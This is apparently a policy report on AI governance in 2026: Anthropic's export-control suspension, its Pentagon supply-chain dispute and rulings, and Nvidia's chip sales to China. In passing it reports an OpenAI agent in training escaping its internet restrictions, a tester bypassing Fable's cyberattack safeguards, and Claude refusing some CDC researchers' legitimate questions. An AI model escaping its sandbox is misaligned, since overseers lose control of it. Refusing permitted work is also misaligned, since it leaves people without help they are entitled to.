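Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to match that commitment. Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta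 Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, since Meta had delayed a model on its own.

Evaluators inside a company don't slow it down, so the two firms had promised the easiest of the three steps. Agreeing on a pace would be harder, partly because of antitrust risk.

Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei called for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and ways for countries to check one another's promises. He also wanted countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents, according to Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating*. Altman told the council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI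 chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke at the same meeting and rejected the idea that companies were trapped. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him calling the race "the product of choices" that the companies had made. Altman partly agreed, saying that companies had slowed down alone before and would do so again. Two days later OpenAI slowed down alone after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. It paused much of the work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026).

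The governments were divided over global rules for AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global institutions to restrain it. The day before, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

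The United States and China then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel resembles Amodei's idea of notifying other countries, but the two governments had been discussing such a system before he spoke. The White House Accord followed a week later but involved only American companies. The executives had plenty of access to governments, but the government whose support they most needed did not give them international rules.

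### What Washington can already do

The American government has many ways to direct technology companies, though Congress wrote most of them for other purposes.

| Power | What officials can do | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Make companies put government orders first, pay to expand production, and demand information | President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests; Trump cancelled that order in 2025 | Companies would probably go to court if officials used it to make them change a model |
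| Export controls | Require a licence before a company shares technology with foreigners | The order to Anthropic in June 2026 | The law may not cover people who only use a model online |
| Sanctions | Forbid dealings with foreign governments, companies and people | Limits on cloud services for Russia | The law protects the exchange of information |
| Licences | Refuse permission or attach conditions | SpaceX needs permission to launch rockets and use radio frequencies | No federal law requires a licence to train a model |
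| Equity stakes | Buy part of a company | The government acquired about 10% of Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion | Large stakes in frontier developers would now be very expensive, and a small one may bring little control |
| Procurement | Choose suppliers, set contract terms and exclude companies | The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic | The government is a small customer |

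Contracts give the government much less influence than they did when it bought every American chip. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, put Anthropic's Pentagon contract at up to $200 million and its annualised revenue in May 2026 at more than $47 billion. The contract was worth less than half of one per cent of a year's revenue at that rate. In June the government used a stronger power than contracting.

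### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public. It offered Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. A tester, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account through David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Another official, quoted by IAPP, said they had begged the company for hours.

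The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived on 12 June, led Anthropic to switch off both models for everybody. Its restrictions covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not easily judge the danger.

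The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security notes that officials had often sent them to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and the legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

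The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code, and in 2016 the department had said that briefly seeing an item did not necessarily count as a release. Officials could argue that access is enough because a rival can train its own model on the answers to a great many questions. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later.

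The department let selected American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June, before lifting the controls completely. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the terms of the final letter, dated 30 June, were that Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic also promised officials access to models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, and added filters that sent some ordinary programming requests to an older model. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman's objection to "the government picking the customers".

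One government letter, on uncertain legal grounds, made Anthropic withdraw its best models worldwide within hours, and the company made concessions to get them back. This is strong evidence against the claim that companies are beyond the state's control. But the government apparently learned of the problem from another company, and it did not stop Anthropic from developing new models. Companies had also benefited earlier that month when officials, after lobbying, cut the period for voluntary testing before a model's release from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

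Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of both a standard process for judging security risks and measures short of a shutdown. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing, and Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear law. Both sides therefore supported some state control but disagreed about whether officials could improvise it.

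### Countries that own neither

Allied governments depend on both the companies and Washington. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but the order covered foreign government testers too. Woodward and Rogoyski note French President Macron's warning that Europeans could not build on models that might disappear overnight. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) found politicians from rival parties, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, calling for Europe to have its own AI.

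In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that Europeans who saw the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them misread it, because it may have reflected a real security concern. That is plausible, since the order also hurt American users. But losing a service harms a hospital or bank whatever the other government intended, and officials could cut off allies on purpose next time. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a less drastic arrangement, in which Washington allows some countries stronger versions of a model than others. At the G7, governments discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which would exclude every other country.

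Satellite navigation is an instructive precedent. The United States reduced the accuracy of civilian GPS signals until 2000 and could still deny them in a crisis afterwards. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Frontier AI would be much harder to duplicate, because the United States and China control about 90% of the compute and the cost of competing rises every year. They recommend that smaller countries combine several partial protections:

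- negotiated guarantees of access
- computers at home on which to run models
- open-weight models in reserve
- capacity shared with neighbouring countries
- investment in skilled people and in ordinary cybersecurity

Local hosting and open-weight models protect against different losses. Germany is developing an AI system for its public services with OpenAI, but the German company SAP will host it. That helps to keep the data under German law, though an American order could still stop OpenAI from supplying new models. Open-weight models would get around such an order, but several of the most capable ones come from Chinese companies, and Beijing could restrict future releases. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that the June order has already sent European and Asian customers looking for alternatives, including Chinese ones.

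Some allies can bargain because they control something the Americans need. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines and Japan has Tokyo Electron's, and Weymouth thinks such companies shape which countries join a bloc. Gulf states offer energy and money instead. Most countries have none of these, and he expects them to end up in subordinate roles, with less control over their own digital infrastructure whichever bloc they join.

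## Whether a company may limit what the military does with its model

The American armed forces also depend on AI companies, although the US government has far more power over those companies than allied governments do. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether a company that sells a model to the military may forbid some lawful uses of it. The Pentagon wanted elected leaders and the law to decide how the military uses AI, and it feared that a supplier with its own conditions could fail it in a war. Anthropic wanted to set terms as other sellers do, and its supporters think a company's freedom to refuse protects the public from abuse. Two federal courts have ruled on the Pentagon's response, one in favor of each side.

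### Google and Project Maven

Google faced a similar question in 2018, but the pressure came from its own staff. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video, and Google supplied some of the AI. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would let the contract lapse in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

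The military continued the project with other contractors, chiefly Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. Google gradually returned to military work, and in February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. By then several of Google's rivals were also selling AI to the armed forces.

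Google had stopped supplying a service, and the Pentagon did not punish it. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying one under two conditions, but by then the Pentagon had decided to accept none.

### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic held a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the public one and could be used for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous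 warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomy, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

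On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Another dispute was already developing: American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and news reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's view that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

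Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said his other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

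The next afternoon Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company that did business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

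Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, when Anthropic received the notice, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a draft contract and told him they were "very close". The talks failed, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By 1 May it had agreements with several other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks.

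### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability to the public. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and funds the armed forces, and officers who break the laws of war can go to prison. Nobody outside Anthropic chose its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If he may rule out one lawful kind of operation, the next supplier may rule out another, and the country's defence would come to depend on the opinions of people whom voters cannot remove. Amodei accepted much of this, writing in his public refusal that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

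Officials also argued that the military can't rely on a supplier that might withhold something during a war. Michael warned in a memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits, but a commander facing incoming missiles may not have time to do so.

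In 2025 Claude also refused to answer certain questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the government's lawyers later cited this as a warning. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which has safeguards that Claude Gov mostly lacks, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Military software usually reaches its users through several companies, which makes a developer's conditions on use harder to follow. Palantir and other contractors build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic's limits could bind an officer who has never read them. If each developer had its own list of forbidden uses, someone would have to check which model each program used before an operation. With a single standard of lawful use, military lawyers could apply the rules they already know.

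Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, presents this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military relies on for essential work keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This claim is narrower than Trump's and Hegseth's, and easier to defend, because it leaves Anthropic free to refuse the military's business.

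Some of the Pentagon's factual claims are weaker. The California court found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model the Pentagon has installed or switch it off. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door. The remaining concern is about future versions, which the Pentagon will want and only Anthropic can train.

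Michael has also described the restrictions more broadly than the court record does. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan site. He asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The court record describes an offer to drop every restriction except those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Michael may have meant the terms Anthropic sets for ordinary business customers, who would include many defence contractors.

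### The case for a company's right to refuse

Anthropic could argue that, in ordinary commerce, sellers often limit how customers use their products, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had similar agreements with three other developers, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. Despite Anthropic's refusal, the armed forces could still have done anything lawful using another company's software.

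A developer also knows things about its model that a buyer may not. Amodei told Michael that the two limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. On this view, the limit on autonomous weapons is like an aircraft maker's maximum safe altitude. But an air force can decide to exceed that altitude in an emergency, while the Pentagon would have had to break its contract to exceed Anthropic's limit. The comparison fits surveillance less well, because although Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended, it also opposed mass surveillance on principle, however well the software worked.

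Restricting a model to lawful uses can be a weak limit when the technology is new. American law doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Officials can also buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of these records, but an AI system could combine them into a profile of almost everybody. In secret programmes, the government's own lawyers decide most legal questions, which may never reach a court.

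Some people see a company's refusal as a check on abuse. A government that wanted to watch its whole population has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them have refused. AI systems could let a small group do the same work. The company that trains the model may then be one of the few outsiders in a position to object.

But one company can do little by itself if its competitors will sell what it refuses to sell. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but said its contract also included existing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and that it would keep its own technical safeguards. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". If he was right, his refusal made the Pentagon change supplier and made the issue public, but may not have prevented the uses he feared. Otherwise, his company could probably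 have protected most of what it cared about with different wording.

A private check on the military can also go wrong. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help with missile defence, and its owners would not have to answer to voters. Musk's decisions about Starlink in Ukraine show how much one owner's judgement can affect a war. Anthropic's limits were less arbitrary because the company wrote them into its terms before any operation began, and the Pentagon knew about them when it signed. A supplier that decides during a battle what it will allow is much more dangerous than one that announces two exceptions beforehand, even if officials dislike both.

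### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a supplier. Congress wrote both to address sabotage and espionage, but their definitions differ by a few words. The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law for fiscal 2011, after senators worried about attacks on military networks | A 2018 law on supply-chain risks in what federal agencies buy |
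| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who reviews a challenge | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
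| Was the exclusion retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that FASCSA lets a company that has received notice of an exclusion go straight to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, but the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

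Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on almost everything. She read § 3252 as aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not at open disputes over a contract. The government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect, so it was left with the claim that it could not trust Anthropic. It based that claim on the company's public criticism and its questions about one operation. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Officials must tell Congress which less drastic measures they considered, and Hegseth mentioned none in his letters to the committees. The Pentagon's rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

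Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking. A company making this claim must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment and that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same even without the speech. Lin cited Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because of the company's hostility in the press. Anthropic's terms had included the same two limits for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk.

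Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic had no legal basis, as the government's lawyers conceded. Judge Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude and said it could choose another supplier. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit held that "manipulate" does not imply bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one for ever, so the company could affect how a military system works. The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" without first examining each contractor's use of Claude.

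Katsas and Rao rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had no chance to respond before the exclusion. The Pentagon had said the matter was urgent, and the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The department sent its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply, and rejected it on 3 June. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing wouldn't have changed the result. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on AI policy.

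Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deliberate deception. She thought the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

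The two courts disagreed less about the statutes than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, because that law has a narrower definition. The courts disagreed directly about why the Pentagon acted, and there the evidence supports each court on a different point. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February was about the contract term and came before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal probably explains why the Pentagon ended the relationship. It explains less well why officials went further and banned all business with military contractors, a ban they could not defend in court. The officials' language about arrogance and ideology supports Lin's answer. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products, which would be a good reason for going further, but she noted that Michael's memorandum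 had not mentioned this reason.

Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, every frontier developer could "manipulate" its product, because each trains its own models and can change the next version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models. The law still requires a secretary to have reasonable grounds, and a supplier's refusal to promise all lawful uses may be one. But if every developer meets the definition, a secretary has a great deal of freedom in choosing which to exclude.

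Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis of the decision, applies the majority's reasoning to other businesses. It raises the question of whether a logistics contractor becomes a supply-chain risk by refusing to send employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company by threatening to cut off a customer that doesn't pay. The majority might distinguish these cases because neither company is changing how its product works. But the logistics contractor would still be withholding something the military needs, which was the Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic.

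### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's findings.

A week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they stressed that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he signed the determination. They called "conclusion first and justification later" a sign of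 pretext. They also predicted that developers would stop building safeguards if a safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them excluded. The best-known signatories served Democratic presidents, but the group had served in administrations of both parties. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians also filed in support.

The Trump administration opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because since 2018 the full court has overturned three major rulings that had favoured the executive branch. The petition was still undecided when he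 wrote on 20 November, and the losing side could also go to the Supreme Court.

Until then the exclusion stands, but its reach is unclear. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, points out that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had also suggested that some systems must not contain Claude even when nobody uses it for a government contract, which may go further than the law allows. A contractor that uses Claude for payroll can't easily tell whether it is breaking the rules.

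### What the Pentagon lost and how it replaced it

Most civilian offices gave up Claude quickly. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the first week, and other agencies blocked access within days. One Anthropic partner with a contract for the Food and Drug Administration moved to a competitor's model. One would expect this where staff use a model for general office work, because several companies sell similar models. Nextgov reported in July that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users, so the Pentagon could also offer AI widely without Claude.

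Replacing the model in military operations was more difficult. According to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays, the armed forces used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In November Michael said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. That suggests the Pentagon replaced the model in its most sensitive work within about eight months. Michael didn't say how well the replacements performed, and he had good reason not to admit a problem.

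The government still wanted at least one Anthropic product. In April, a few weeks after the Pentagon had called the company an unacceptable risk, White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". Accepting this model would be strange if officials truly feared that Anthropic would sabotage its products. They may have judged that the risk was worth taking to defend computer networks but not to fight a war. Either way, they apparently had no equally good replacement for Mythos that spring.

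Trade associations told Lin that contractors among their members had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and begun redesigning products that included Claude. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told it they were worried about the designation. Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, though Lin's injunction prevented much of that. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest amount any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

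Anthropic could refuse without losing much revenue because the Pentagon was a small customer. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers, and developers overtake one another so often that any gap in quality would probably be brief. If there had been only one good model, officials would have had a strong reason to force the company to supply it, and the company's refusal would have been a real obstacle to the military.

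The Pentagon had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, and only a contract stopped it from using them as it liked, though the Pentagon had no right to the next version. Excluding the company protected the Pentagon from a future refusal but also guaranteed the loss that officials said they feared. The designation let Hegseth punish Anthropic and warn other suppliers, but it did not let him obtain the model on his own terms.

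### What evidence would settle it

A ruling by the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court would decide whether FASCSA reaches a supplier that openly refuses a use. It would not decide whether the Pentagon's fears were justified or whether Anthropic's limits did any good. Several kinds of evidence would help, though most of it is classified or confidential:

- tests of Claude and its replacements on the same military tasks, before and after the change
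- a record of how often Claude Gov refused lawful requests, and whether any refusal harmed an operation
- the full text of the agreements with OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers, including any limits they kept
- error rates for current models in choosing targets, compared with those of trained people
- a count of the times when officials wanted to use Claude for something that the two limits prohibited

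The most important question is whether the Pentagon wanted to use the model for autonomous weapons or for the mass analysis of Americans' data. If it never wanted to do either, Anthropic's conditions did not restrict it in practice, and the argument was about who had the right to decide. If it did, the public has a much stronger interest in knowing what it planned. Amodei and Hegseth both said that the law should govern the armed forces, and Congress could remove much of their disagreement by writing rules for both uses. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had banned, regardless of a company's terms of service.

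## Whether companies' commercial interests pass the lead to a rival

Some critics worry less about what American companies refuse to sell to their own government, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, than about what they sell abroad. A company that sells to a rival country may strengthen it, because the rival's engineers can study the products and sometimes copy them. But foreign sales also help pay for the next generation of technology, and a rival that can buy from American suppliers has less reason to replace them.

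Chinese developers can get American AI technology by buying chips, renting them in another country, training on the outputs of American models, stealing their weights or downloading the models that American companies publish. American companies profit from some of these routes and lose from others.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Before Washington restricted sales, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and China once provided 13% of its revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, because it feared they would help China modernise its armed forces. The limits depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. According to Mondaq's *Higher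 Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the department replaced that test a year later with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size. It also extended the licence rules to 43 countries, because chips were reaching China through third countries.

Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits. The US government has changed its policy several times since. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) cover the first two changes in the table.

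| Date | Change in US policy | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and for more chipmaking equipment | Chinese firms found it harder to make AI chips of their own |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule: licences worldwide, limits for many countries and a control on model weights | The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
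| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Nvidia warned of $5.5 billion in write-downs |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 | Some sales, which Nvidia ended in November |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | China threatened countermeasures |

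Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip was a generation behind Nvidia's best but could still train modern models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set these conditions:

- Nvidia may send China no more than half as many of the chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
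- It must certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American buyers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipments.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and Nvidia must list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The US government took 25% of the value of Nvidia's H200 chips bound for China as an import tariff. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they had to pass through the United States before going to China. That route gave Beijing a reason for suspicion, and Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

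By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. No chips had arrived, because Beijing had advised the companies to hold back. Some deliveries followed, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, which covers the H200 and other chips of its generation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Most must therefore have been sold in other quarters or be distributors' stock, unless the 600,000 estimate is wrong.

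On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), believes China had already largely refused the chips by then.

### Do the sales help or hurt China's chipmakers?

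Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called US chip export controls a failure in May 2025. He said they made Chinese companies buy from domestic chipmakers and led Beijing to invest heavily in its own supply chain, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

The early American chip industry gives his argument some support. Fairchild learned to make chips cheaply because the government bought them while they were expensive, and a ban on Nvidia's best products gives Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a similar group of early customers. Developers who buy Nvidia's chips also keep writing programs in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei later. American officials seem to have accepted much of this in December 2025, when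 they allowed exports of the H200 but not of newer chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

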